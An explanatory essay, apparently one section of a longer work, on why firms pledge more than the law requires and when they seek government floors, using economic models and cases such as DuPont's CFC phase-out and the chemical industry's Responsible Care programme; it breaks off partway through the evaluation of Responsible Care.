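# Voluntary industry commitments above the legal minimum, and the case for government floors

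## What a legal minimum is, and why a firm promises more than the law asks

Companies often publicly promise to do more than the law requires, and some later ask government to make every competitor do the same. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, car makers, egg producers and retailers have all made such promises. So have frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current highest capability. Economists and political scientists usually call the practice self-regulation, and have studied it most closely in pollution control, where emissions can be measured.

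A legal minimum, or legal floor, is the lowest standard the law allows. Every firm must meet it, and any firm may exceed it. Under a minimum wage law, for example, a shop can pay its workers more than the set wage but not less.

A pledge is a public promise, by a firm or a whole industry, to meet a standard that no law requires of it. *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2015) gives the example of Chipotle, an American burrito chain. Chipotle told customers that it bought no pork from farms that kept pigs in small pens and dosed them heavily with antibiotics, although the law allowed it to. In January 2015 it announced that it would stop selling pork at about 600 restaurants, apparently because some suppliers had broken the standard. Frontier AI developers put many of their pledges into a safety framework, a published document that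 names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the developer will apply at each.

In a country with both national and state law, a national standard can leave the states room to go further or take that room away. A floor law leaves it. The American federal minimum wage works this way: a state may set a higher wage, and employers there must pay it. A ceiling law forbids the states to require more. Imagine a national law that fixes the wording of allergy labels and bars any state from demanding a longer warning. Federal override is the displacement of state laws by a national law on the same matter. If one state had already required a sesame warning, and the new national law left sesame out and displaced state labelling rules, that warning would lapse. (Lawyers call this pre-emption. Economists use the same word for a pledge that heads off a law, which is a quite different thing and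 is better called forestalling.)

### Four reasons to go further than the law

The most obvious reason for a firm to promise more than the law asks is that somebody will pay for it. Some customers prefer a cleaner product, and some employees and investors prefer a firm they approve of. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) classes these as market motives, distinct from political ones. A firm will make every improvement that pays for itself regardless of what politicians do, so a political motive has to explain anything it does beyond that.

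The market motive is weak when customers cannot judge what they are buying, as when they cannot tell from the meat how a pig was raised. In the basic version of Volden and Wiseman's model, a firm whose quality the public cannot observe makes the low-quality product, whatever standard the government recommends. Their real-world example is timber companies, which faced boycotts in the 1980s and began to advertise environmentally friendly harvesting. In 1991 the British arm of the World Wildlife Fund reported that several of these claims were evasive at best and lies at worst. Customers also may not care much. An account of research in the field from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) mentions evidence of shoppers who watch the price and take little interest in corporate virtue. Denicolò (2008) points out in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* that the motive is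 also a poor explanation when the firm sells an intermediate product or has cleaned up a process that no shopper sees.

A firm can also suffer for what its competitors do. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that people can see the smog over Los Angeles but cannot tell which plant it came from. One careless plant then damages the reputation of all of them, which gives the industry a reason to adopt a common standard. But each member then has a reason to free-ride, benefiting from the reputation or safety that others' efforts produce without contributing. Lenox and Nash, cited by Volden and Wiseman, argued that a trade association needs workable sanctions to attract good performers to its scheme. Without sanctions, the scheme appeals most to firms that want the credit for membership without doing the work.

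Firms also use pledges to forestall laws, promising enough that the public or lawmakers no longer find a law worth the effort. Maxwell and colleagues quote the technical director of the American home appliance association, who said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

Finally, a firm may exceed the standard to bring about a stricter law, by showing the regulator that compliance is cheap. In Denicolò's account, the government does not know what a cleaner technology costs and, given its current beliefs, would not require the industry to use it. A firm that is better at using the technology than its rival would gain from a rule that binds both (a strategy known as raising rivals' costs). The government would not believe the firm if it only said the technology was cheap, because the government knows the firm would want the rule even if the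 technology were expensive. The firm therefore has to adopt the technology early, and bear the expense, to make its claim credible.

Denicolò offers the oil refiner Arco as an example. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its new fuel standard on it, while the refiners' association strongly opposed the rules. Denicolò concedes that a firm can signal that compliance is cheap only under narrow conditions. The firm must gain from the rule despite its own higher costs, it must care enough about profits after the rule takes effect, and the rule must be worth having only if compliance is cheap. The signal can also mislead, because a firm that stands to gain enough from the rule will sometimes adopt the technology even though it is expensive. The government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

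### How a pledge heads off a law

Later writers on forestalling often return to the model of Maxwell and colleagues, which appeared as a working paper in 1998 and in a journal in 2000. It has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. The public then sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result is a compulsory standard. Finally, the firms produce and sell, at costs that rise with the total cut in pollution.

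Before people can lobby for a cut in pollution, they have to learn what the pollution does to them, work out which remedy would help, and agree on what to ask for. When firms cut pollution voluntarily, the public avoids the work and expense of campaigning. A smaller voluntary cut can therefore leave people as well off as a larger one they had to fight for.

Suppose a law would cut pollution by 50 units, each worth 1 to the public, and the campaign to pass it would cost 20. Winning the law would leave the public 50 − 20 = 30 ahead. If firms have already cut 30 units voluntarily, the campaign would add only 20 more units at a cost of 20. Nobody then has a reason to start it, so pollution falls by 30 units instead of 50.

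If the campaign costs 40, the law is worth only 10 after costs, and a voluntary cut of 10 is enough to stop people from campaigning. If the campaign costs 50, the firms don't need to do anything. So the harder it is for people to organise, the less an industry has to offer them to prevent a law.

The pattern can break when campaigning costs are low. If a campaign costs only 5, firms must make a voluntary cut of 45, which is nearly as much as the law would require, and they may prefer to fight the law instead. Voluntary cuts can disappear altogether when campaigning costs fall below some level. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that a government that subsidises consumer campaigners may make campaigning so easy that firms abandon self-regulation, which can leave both sides worse off.

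In the figures so far, the firms gain and the public ends up level, at 30 either way. Maxwell and colleagues, however, find that the public gains too, because the voluntary cut stays in place whatever happens next, so a campaign would start from that cut rather than from zero. Firms that have already cut a lot resist further cuts harder, and the public presses less hard, so the law would add less than it otherwise would. The total would still be higher than if the firms had done nothing.

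Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10 units of voluntary cut raise the total a campaign would reach by 2, and that the campaign still costs 20. After a voluntary cut of 30, a campaign would bring the total to 56, worth 36 after costs. That is more than 30, so the public would campaign. The firms must cut 37.5 units to prevent this, since a campaign would then reach 57.5, which is also worth 37.5 after costs. Without any voluntary cut, the public would have campaigned and been left with 30 after costs, so it gains 7.5. The firms cut 12.5 units less than the 50 the law would have demanded, and they spend nothing on lobbying. But the air is dirtier than it would have been under the law, and the public is better off only because it avoided the cost of a campaign.

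This result applies to actual pledges only if the cut is binding. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind firms that build the cut into their plant, sell an environmental group the right to dictate their methods, or tie their image irrevocably to the promise. By their account, a promise that a firm can drop once public pressure fades has no strategic effect. The proof also requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on a genuine effort by the firms.

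The pledge also has to meet only a low standard, which is to do better than a political fight that already produces too little pollution control, because the public is more numerous than the firms and free-rides more. Maxwell and colleagues say that self-regulation can end up even further from the best level of control than the fight would have.

Firms also face a free-rider problem, because each would like the others to make the pollution cuts that prevent a new law. If they cannot coordinate, some voluntary cuts that would have been profitable for the industry as a whole never happen. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms agree on pollution limits.

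In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, self-regulation raises welfare if the regulator can only legislate, but lowers it if the regulator can first negotiate an agreement with the firm. The firm negotiates because a law might follow, and the regulator pushes for that law only as far as the expected gain justifies the effort. If the firm has already made some cuts, a law would add less, so the regulator pushes less hard. The law then becomes less likely, and the firm can hold out for softer terms.

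### What the evidence on forestalling supports

From 1987 American factories had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which published the figures. Maxwell and colleagues followed 17 of these chemicals, state by state. Releases of the 17 fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them at the time. To measure the threat of a law, the researchers counted the members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. Such members care about pollution and have already done much of the work of organising.

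States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by their main polluting industries. One more member per thousand residents (the average state had a little over two) was associated with releases lower by about 5 per cent of the average. Because people who care about the environment may also move to clean states, Maxwell and colleagues here used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting, rather than the raw figures.

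This fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. A state with many conservationists may also have neighbours who complain, shoppers who switch brands and local newspapers that print the figures, and any of these could persuade a factory manager to act even if no new law was likely. There are also no figures from before the reporting rule, so no one can say how much of the fall the rule itself caused.

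Experiments test more directly whether voluntary programmes weaken demand for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes by firms and measured how much they wanted stricter rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced that demand in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. Their earlier working paper (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2017) reported a reduction only when nearly all companies took part. On either account, a single firm's pledge is a poor way to forestall regulation. The experiments measured what people wanted, however, and a legislature may act differently.

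### Why a firm may hide how cheaply it could comply

A firm often has good reason not to show what it can do, although everything above assumes that it gains by showing it. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) models a regulator who sets a pollution standard for a firm without knowing what pollution control costs the firm. The firm also pays a tax on each unit it emits. If it considered only this year's costs, it would keep cutting emissions until cutting one more unit cost as much as the tax it saved, or θC′(q) = τ. Here q is the size of the cut, C′(q) is the basic cost of cutting one more unit, θ is a multiplier that is higher for firms with higher costs, and τ is the tax per unit.

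For a low-cost firm, that point lies beyond the standard. But the regulator knows the tax and sees the cut, so she can work out θ and raise the standard next year to suit a firm with costs that low. Suppose the firm saves 5 this year by going beyond the standard, then pays 3 more every year under the tighter one. After two years of the tighter standard, it has lost more than it saved. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

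In the model, the firms with the lowest costs still reveal themselves under certain conditions, while others that would profit this year from exceeding the standard only meet it. The regulator does best to start with a looser standard than she otherwise would, so that more firms reveal themselves. Puller (2006) describes a related problem with rules meant to force new technology. Firms know that a regulator who depends on the industry to invent the clean method has reason to ease the rule if the industry doesn't invent it.

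Ambec and Coria checked their model against data on Swedish boilers, for which local authorities set individual limits on nitrogen oxides. Larger boilers also paid a national tax on the same emissions. Authorities had revised 60 per cent of the standards for taxed boilers and 41 per cent of those for untaxed ones. The first revision was also markedly stricter for taxed boilers, but there was no difference in strictness across all revisions taken together. So regulators seem to revise standards sooner for firms they know more about. These comparisons do not show whether firms held back for fear of earlier revisions.

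Denicolò's firm advertises its low costs, while Ambec and Coria's firm hides them, mostly because the new rule applies to different firms in each case. A Swedish boiler owner who reveals low costs gets a stricter limit for that boiler, whereas Arco wanted a standard that would bind every refiner in California. A firm benefits from showing that compliance is cheap when the resulting rule hurts a competitor more, but harms itself when the rule applies to it alone.

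### How to tell whether a pledge changed conduct

Whether a pledge counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. The voluntary cut of 30 in the worked example is a gain of 30 if no law was coming, but a loss of 20 if it replaced a law that would have cut 50. Nobody can observe the law that did not pass, so most evaluations test only whether the firms that signed behaved differently from how they would have behaved without signing.

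Answering that requires a baseline, the level from which change is measured. The EPA's 33/50 programme shows why the choice of baseline matters. In February 1991 the agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Cuts that firms had made between 1988 and the programme's launch therefore counted towards its goals. Maxwell and colleagues note that critics accused the agency of overstating its results.

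Measuring a pledge's effect also requires a comparison group of similar cases that the pledge did not cover. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 per cent. Much of the drop therefore looks like a general trend, and the programme can account for at most the remaining 20 points. Even that may be too high, since the agency chose the 17 chemicals and their releases may already have been falling faster. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme worked as a hint of regulation to come, in which case its effect came mostly from that threat and very little from the promise.

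The selection effect is the error of crediting a pledge with differences between signers and non-signers that existed beforehand. Suppose signers emit 60 units each before a pledge and 45 after it, while non-signers go from 100 to 75. Both groups have cut emissions by a quarter, so the pledge has had no visible effect, even though signers end up much cleaner. Comparing percentage changes instead of final levels avoids this mistake, but it doesn't account for firms that sign because they already plan to improve.

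Few industries offer figures good enough for such a test, but four simpler questions help in judging any pledge. The first is how demanding it was compared with what the firms were already doing. The second is who checked it. An independent audit, in which an outside body checks the firm and reports what it finds, is worth more than the firm's word, which was all that timber buyers had in the 1980s. The third is what the penalty was for breaking it. The 33/50 programme had none, either for missing the targets or for never joining. The fourth is whether the industry asked for a law, since some firms make pledges in the hope of preventing one, whereas a firm that expects a law to help it gain on its rivals may lobby for it.

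Chipotle did not always keep its pledge when it became expensive. In 2013, when naturally raised beef ran short, it served conventional beef and told its customers so. In 2015, it gave up sales of pork to keep its standard.

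## Why some firms then ask for a law, and the arguments for and against a legal floor

When Chipotle gave up pork sales to keep its standard, nothing stopped other restaurants from serving the pork it had refused. Every firm in an industry may want all of them to keep a costly standard, even though each would earn more by dropping it. The table illustrates this as a game between two firms, A and B. The first number in each pair is A's yearly profit and the second is B's.

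| | B keeps the standard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 7, 7 | 2, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B keeps the standard, A earns 7 by keeping it too and 12 by dropping it, since its lower costs let it undercut B. If B drops the standard, A earns 2 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. A therefore does better to drop it whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both drop it and earn 5, although each would rather have the 7 they would earn if both kept it. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

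A promise doesn't change these figures unless the firm loses something by breaking it. Competing year after year might create such a loss, if each firm keeps the standard only until the other drops it. A firm that drops it first gains 5 in the first year (12 instead of 7) and then loses 2 in every later year (5 instead of 7). After three of those later years it has lost more than it gained, so a firm that looks that far ahead will keep its pledge without any law. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one year's lead is worth far more than 5.

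A law changes these payoffs by adding a penalty. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a firm that drops the standard, and the fine is F, so the expected penalty is pF. If B keeps the standard, A earns 7 by keeping it and 12 − pF by dropping it, so A does better to keep it when pF is above 5. If B drops the standard, A earns 2 by keeping it and 5 − pF by dropping it, so pF only has to be above 3. When pF is above 5, each firm therefore does best by keeping the standard, whatever the other does. This requires a fine of more than 20 if inspectors catch one offender in four, or more than 50 if they catch one in ten.

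A weaker law can leave an honest firm worse off than no law. If the expected penalty is 4, a firm whose rival complies earns more by breaking the law (12 − 4 = 8) than by complying (7). A firm whose rival breaks the law earns more by complying (2) than by breaking it too (5 − 4 = 1). So one firm complies and earns 2, while the other breaks the law and earns 8. The complying firm earned 5 before the law existed. A firm that wants a law to make its rivals comply should therefore also want inspectors, because inspections raise the expected penalty.

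Under the stronger law nobody pays a fine and each firm earns 7 instead of 5, so each would accept up to 2 a year in paperwork and inspection costs to have the law. A firm can also consistently drop a standard this year while lobbying for a law that would force it to meet that standard next year.

Other firms want a law because customers will trust it. Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the forestalling model, gives an example in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). The Organic Trade Association campaigned for years for federal standards on what counts as organic produce. After it won them, its representative forecast rapid growth for dairy and soy products that carried the government's seal. Volden and Wiseman (2012), in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, model this by assuming that buyers value good quality more when the government has set a high standard. In the model,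 firms then make the better product even at costs that would otherwise deter them, provided that buyers can see the difference.

### Rules that cost a rival more

The two firms in the game are identical, so a law helps them equally. Where firms differ, one may want a rule because it will hurt the others more. Denicolò traces the idea of raising rivals' costs to a 1983 paper by Salop and Scheffman, which lists regulation among the ways to do it.

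The strategy doesn't require good conduct. Lyon cites a book by Ackerman and Hassler on American clean-air law in the 1970s. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal joined with western environmentalists to win a rule that every new coal-fired power station must have scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, whatever coal it burned. Western mines sold low-sulphur coal, which lost much of its advantage once every new station had to buy scrubbers anyway.

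In Denicolò's model, the firm first raises its own costs to persuade the government that a stricter rule would be cheap. One of his numerical examples, put into dollars, shows when this works. Two firms sell the same product, for which nobody would pay more than $8. To keep the sums simple, the dirty method of making it costs nothing per unit. The clean method costs the better-placed firm either nothing or $1 a unit, and costs its rival $2 more. Both firms know which, but the government does not.

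When both firms use the dirty method, the price is $2.67, and each firm's profit is indexed to 100. If a law requires the clean method and it costs the better-placed firm $1 a unit, the price rises to $4. That firm's profit rises to 127, and its rival's falls to 14. If the clean method costs the better-placed firm nothing, the profits are 156 and 25. The better-placed firm gains from the law in both cases, and customers pay for part of that gain.

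A firm that adopts the clean method before there is a law loses no profit if the method doesn't raise its costs. If the method adds $1 a unit, the firm's profit falls from 100 to 56, because its rival is still using the dirty method. It would give up 44 now to gain 27 later, which makes sense only if the period after the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it. If the later period counts for less, only a firm with low costs will adopt the method early, so the government can rely on early adoption as a signal of low costs.

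If the later period counts for more, some high-cost firms will bluff by adopting the clean method early. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the method is cheap, and would pass the law only if the chance were at least 50 per cent. In Denicolò's equilibrium, a high-cost firm then bluffs a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such industries, 20 have a low-cost firm that adopts the method early, and another 20 (a quarter of the remaining 80) have a high-cost firm that bluffs. When the government sees early adoption, there is therefore a 50 per cent chance that the method is cheap. The government legislates only some of the time, since more firms would bluff if it always did, and half of the laws it passes do more harm than good.

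Lyon is more optimistic, arguing that better information improves decisions as long as policymakers weigh the environment, profits and prices even-handedly, and that the danger comes from regulators who favour a particular firm. But the government in Denicolò's model is even-handed and still passes some harmful laws. The harm from these laws offsets the benefit of the good ones, so when the signal is this noisy, the public does no better on average than if the government had left the industry alone.

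There is limited evidence that the strategy is profitable. Denicolò cites a 2005 case study by Brown, which found that refining became more concentrated after California adopted the cleaner gasoline rules that Arco had supported. That fits the theory but doesn't show how much Arco gained.

A firm may also want specific provisions in a law. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level when it decided to testify for compulsory climate legislation. One of its executives said it was particularly important for the law to take past cuts into account in allocating emission permits. A law without that provision would have been worth less to Alcoa but might have helped the climate just as much.

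### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s and sold them under the name Freon for refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. By the 1970s its patents had expired and CFCs had become a commodity with low profit margins, though DuPont was still the world's leading producer. From 1974 scientists found increasingly clear links between CFCs and damage to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

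For about a decade DuPont stayed with the rest of its industry. Denicolò, drawing on a 2004 book by Lyon and Maxwell, reports that by the mid-1980s it had broken with an alliance of CFC producers and begun to lobby for tighter rules. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by 1999. After substantial new evidence of ozone damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999 and accelerated its research into alternatives. By June 1990 governments had amended the Protocol to end production by 2000. Lyon writes that many people credited DuPont's pledge with bringing about the stricter terms.

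DuPont's commercial interests explain all this. It had a substantial lead in producing substitutes and held patents on some of them. The amended Protocol replaced a market in which it earned little on each sale with a growing one in which it could earn much more. Lyon judged that no company benefited more from the amendment.

The dates also fit an explanation more favorable to DuPont, that it responded to the science. It offered to stop production after the new evidence of 1988, and the earlier evidence had been weaker. If DuPont cared only about profit and already led in substitutes, it had less reason to wait for that evidence. But it might have waited even if profit was its only motive, because new evidence makes a law easier to win. We could separate the two motives only if we knew whether DuPont would have supported a phase-out when a competitor led in substitutes.

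Whichever motive it had, DuPont needed a rule that bound every producer. If it alone had stopped making CFCs, its customers could have bought the same chemicals from its competitors, and the ozone layer would have been little better protected.

The case fits Denicolò's model only loosely. The firm in the model switches to the clean method at once and bears the cost, whereas DuPont promised to finish switching eleven years later. Its spending on research was probably the more convincing signal, since a company has little reason to hurry to develop a product it never expects to sell. For the public, Lyon thinks the environmental benefits of the phase-out probably outweighed any loss of competition.

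### What a floor adds to a pledge

Unlike a legal floor, a pledge binds only the firms that make it, and it can be hard to get others to join. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to find cheap ways of reducing toxic emissions at Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan. Emissions fell by 37 per cent and Dow saved $5.6 million a year. Lyon reports that the group then invited 65 other firms to join similar projects and that none accepted. They may have doubted that they would save as much. But if firms turn down a scheme that saved Dow money, few are likely to volunteer for one that costs them money.

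A floor also removes the competitive disadvantage of good conduct. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps the standard alone earns 2 while its rival earns 12, and over time the rival can use the difference to expand. The industry's average conduct then gets worse even if neither firm changes its behaviour, because more of the trade goes to the firm with the lower standard. With an adequate penalty for breaching the floor, the firm that wanted to keep the standard earns 7 and can do so without losing market share to its rival.

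A pledge is also easier to undo than a law. A new chief executive can withdraw it quickly, as can the current one after a bad quarter, while repealing a law takes a legislature. But a law can still weaken if enforcement does. In the game, if a new government cuts the number of inspectors and the chance of detection falls from 25 per cent to 10 per cent, the expected penalty from a fine of 25 drops from 6.25 to 2.5. That is too low to deter either firm, so both drop the standard again even though the law remains in force.

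Relying on pledges can also postpone action. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Lyon adds that government-run voluntary programmes can make a law less likely to pass, because an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects subsidies and technical help should the bill fail.

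Lyon gives the example of President Clinton's energy taxes. The administration proposed several versions in early 1993 and gave up by June because of political resistance. Later that year it produced a climate plan built on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year to encourage energy-efficient technology. Lyon's argument predicts this sequence, but the example doesn't show that industry fought harder because it expected the subsidies, since an energy tax would have met fierce opposition in any case.

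### Objections to a floor

One objection to a legal floor is that firms may come to feel that nobody can ask for more than the law requires, and those that used to do better may slip back. How much this matters depends on where the floor is. Suppose five firms each cut pollution by 40 units and five others cut nothing, an average of 20. If a law then requires a cut of 30 and every firm does exactly that, the leaders do less than before, but the average rises to 30. If the law requires only 15 and every firm again does exactly that, the average falls to 15. The objection is therefore a good reason not to set a floor far below what the leaders already do.

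A legal floor is also unlikely to make every firm stop at the minimum. Customers who paid extra for a better product can keep doing so, and a firm that hopes for an even stricter law has reason to exceed the current one. But pledges made only to prevent the law would lose their purpose once it passed. Volden and Wiseman find that a government standard can make it either easier or harder for activists to push a firm towards higher quality, so theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

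Another objection is that established firms will write the rules to keep out new ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation exists mainly to promote private interests. In Denicolò's example, the established firm doesn't even need to be better at complying. An entrant would earn 100 by sharing the market with the established firm, and entering costs 90, so it enters. If a law adds $1 a unit to both firms' costs, the entrant would earn only 77, so it stays out. The established firm then has the market to itself and earns 172 instead of 100, even after paying the extra $1 a unit.

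That is a real drawback, and a firm's enthusiasm for a law is not evidence that the law is good or bad. The CFC phase-out, for example, suited DuPont and also protected the ozone layer. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts Stigler's view with Andrei Shleifer's, who holds that the growth of regulatory institutions in the twentieth century was efficient.

Some of the harm depends on how lawmakers draft the rule. The scrubber requirement damaged western mines because it prescribed equipment, whereas a limit on sulphur emissions would have let power stations comply by burning cleaner coal. But careful drafting cannot remove the problem in Denicolò's example, where the rule costs both firms the same and still keeps the entrant out. Lawmakers in that case have to decide whether the cleaner product is worth the lost competition.

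Rules also become outdated. Lyon and his colleagues themselves count firms' freedom to choose their own technology as an advantage of voluntary action, whereas politics often produces inflexible and needlessly expensive rules. Governments can update a rule quickly, as they did when they replaced the Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out within about three years. But they had striking new evidence and the support of the leading producer, which lawmakers usually lack. An outdated floor does the least damage when it sets a required result, because firms can then use newer methods to meet or exceed it. A floor that requires a particular device may force firms to keep buying that device after something better has appeared.

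The hardest objection to answer is that regulators know too little to write a good rule. Volden and Wiseman discuss how the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, approached online privacy. In 1998 the commission told Congress that self-regulation might be enough, and in 1999 it still favoured self-regulation, but in May 2000 it recommended legislation. One commissioner, Orson Swindle, dissented, arguing that the majority had ignored the costs. There were also doubts about whether the commission's staff understood the technology well enough to enforce a law. The Clinton administration rejected the recommendation.

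In 2012, Volden and Wiseman judged that self-regulation had worked well, citing the tens of millions of Americans who felt comfortable shopping online. This comfort is weak evidence that companies treated personal data well, because customers could not see how their data was handled. Volden and Wiseman themselves note that it was practically impossible to verify companies' claims about this.

Their other example went badly. In late 2001 four American banking regulators issued a rule that tied the capital a bank had to hold to the grades that private credit-rating agencies gave its securities. This in effect handed supervision of a complicated market to the rating agencies. Banks could press them for good grades and shop around for better ones, and ended up holding too little capital when large numbers of loans failed in the mid-2000s. Volden and Wiseman do not claim that active regulation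 would have prevented the financial crisis of 2008.

The two cases suggest that a regulator who doesn't understand a market well enough to write a rule for it will also struggle to tell whether the industry is regulating itself. An independent audit helps under either approach, provided that the firm cannot choose a more lenient auditor.

Lawsuits can lead firms to make better products where regulators cannot. In Volden and Wiseman's model, a firm makes the better product even without an enforceable rule if courts can impose large penalties, low quality is likely to lead to disasters, and the firm cares enough about its future sales. Further regulation may then add little or even do harm. These conditions are hard to meet, though, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a firm less if it could not pay for the damage it might cause.

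### How pledges and laws affect each other

A firm's voluntary pledge may undermine its own request for a law. To measure how large this effect can be, Malhotra and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described ways companies might regulate themselves, and asked again.

The descriptions varied in how much companies promised and how many companies took part. Companies promised that their plastic containers would have either 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and either all the companies in the industry took part or only half did. The researchers could separate the effects of these two factors by comparing the answers.

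The number of companies that joined mattered more. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing. The figure fell to 4 per cent when every company joined an ambitious programme and to 16 per cent when every company joined a modest one. An industry could therefore get 52 of the 64 percentage points of political benefit by having every company join the modest programme. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that it may therefore be more important for outside bodies to audit what companies do and tell the public.

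These percentages come from simulations, and respondents read a simplified description of a programme, without the criticism and news coverage a real one would get. The ranking of the results is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

If the ranking is right, an industry that pledges together and then asks for a law undermines its own request. A single firm is less likely to do so. When DuPont offered to stop making CFCs, the offer did not suggest that the whole industry had solved the problem, and governments went on to tighten the Protocol. Lyon makes a similar distinction between industries, which act together to protect themselves from regulation, and individual firms, which act alone to gain an advantage over competitors.

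Enforcement seems to encourage firms to check themselves. Volden and Wiseman cite Short and Toffel (2008), who found that firms were more likely to voluntarily audit their own compliance with environmental law if they had recently been the target of government enforcement. Those firms may have had more to fix, or have expected the inspectors to return, but the finding still counts against the idea that regulation crowds out voluntary effort.

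## Chemical makers: the Responsible Care programme and the request for a site-security law

The American chemical industry wrote its own rules on pollution and accidents, partly because it expected the government to write stricter ones. It later wrote rules for guarding chemical sites against terrorists, but this time it also asked Congress to keep a federal law in force.

The rules on pollution and accidents grew out of a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company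 from another, while everyone else judged the industry as a whole.

The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output by volume. In October 1989 they ratified a programme called Responsible Care, which firms had to adopt to belong to the association. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

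Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes dealt with emergency planning with local residents, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and what suppliers and customers did with the chemicals. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered only 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988.

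The codes were less demanding than that figure suggests. They required firms to have certain procedures and specialists, but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

No one outside a company checked what it did, whereas the nuclear industry had outside inspectors. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. One member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limited how far rival firms could punish one another.

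### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox evaluated the programme using the releases that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, had to report to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 Responsible Care firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because these were mostly large companies, they owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity. They took the weights from the EPA's reporting thresholds for accidental spills, which are the amounts of each chemical that a company can spill before it must report the spill. A plant's score is E = Σ(e/r), where e is the pounds of a chemical it released, r is that chemical's threshold, and the sum runs over 246 chemicals. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic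 counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score they expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared each firm with its own record, to allow for lasting differences between firms that the data did not capture, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

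The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued to improve at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, because it also helped to reduce non-members' emissions.

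The selection effect could also distort the comparison, and not always in the programme's favour. If firms join because they find pollution hard to cut and want help or cover, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a firm would be a member from facts that should affect its decision to join but not the pollution of the plant in question. (Economists call such facts instruments.)

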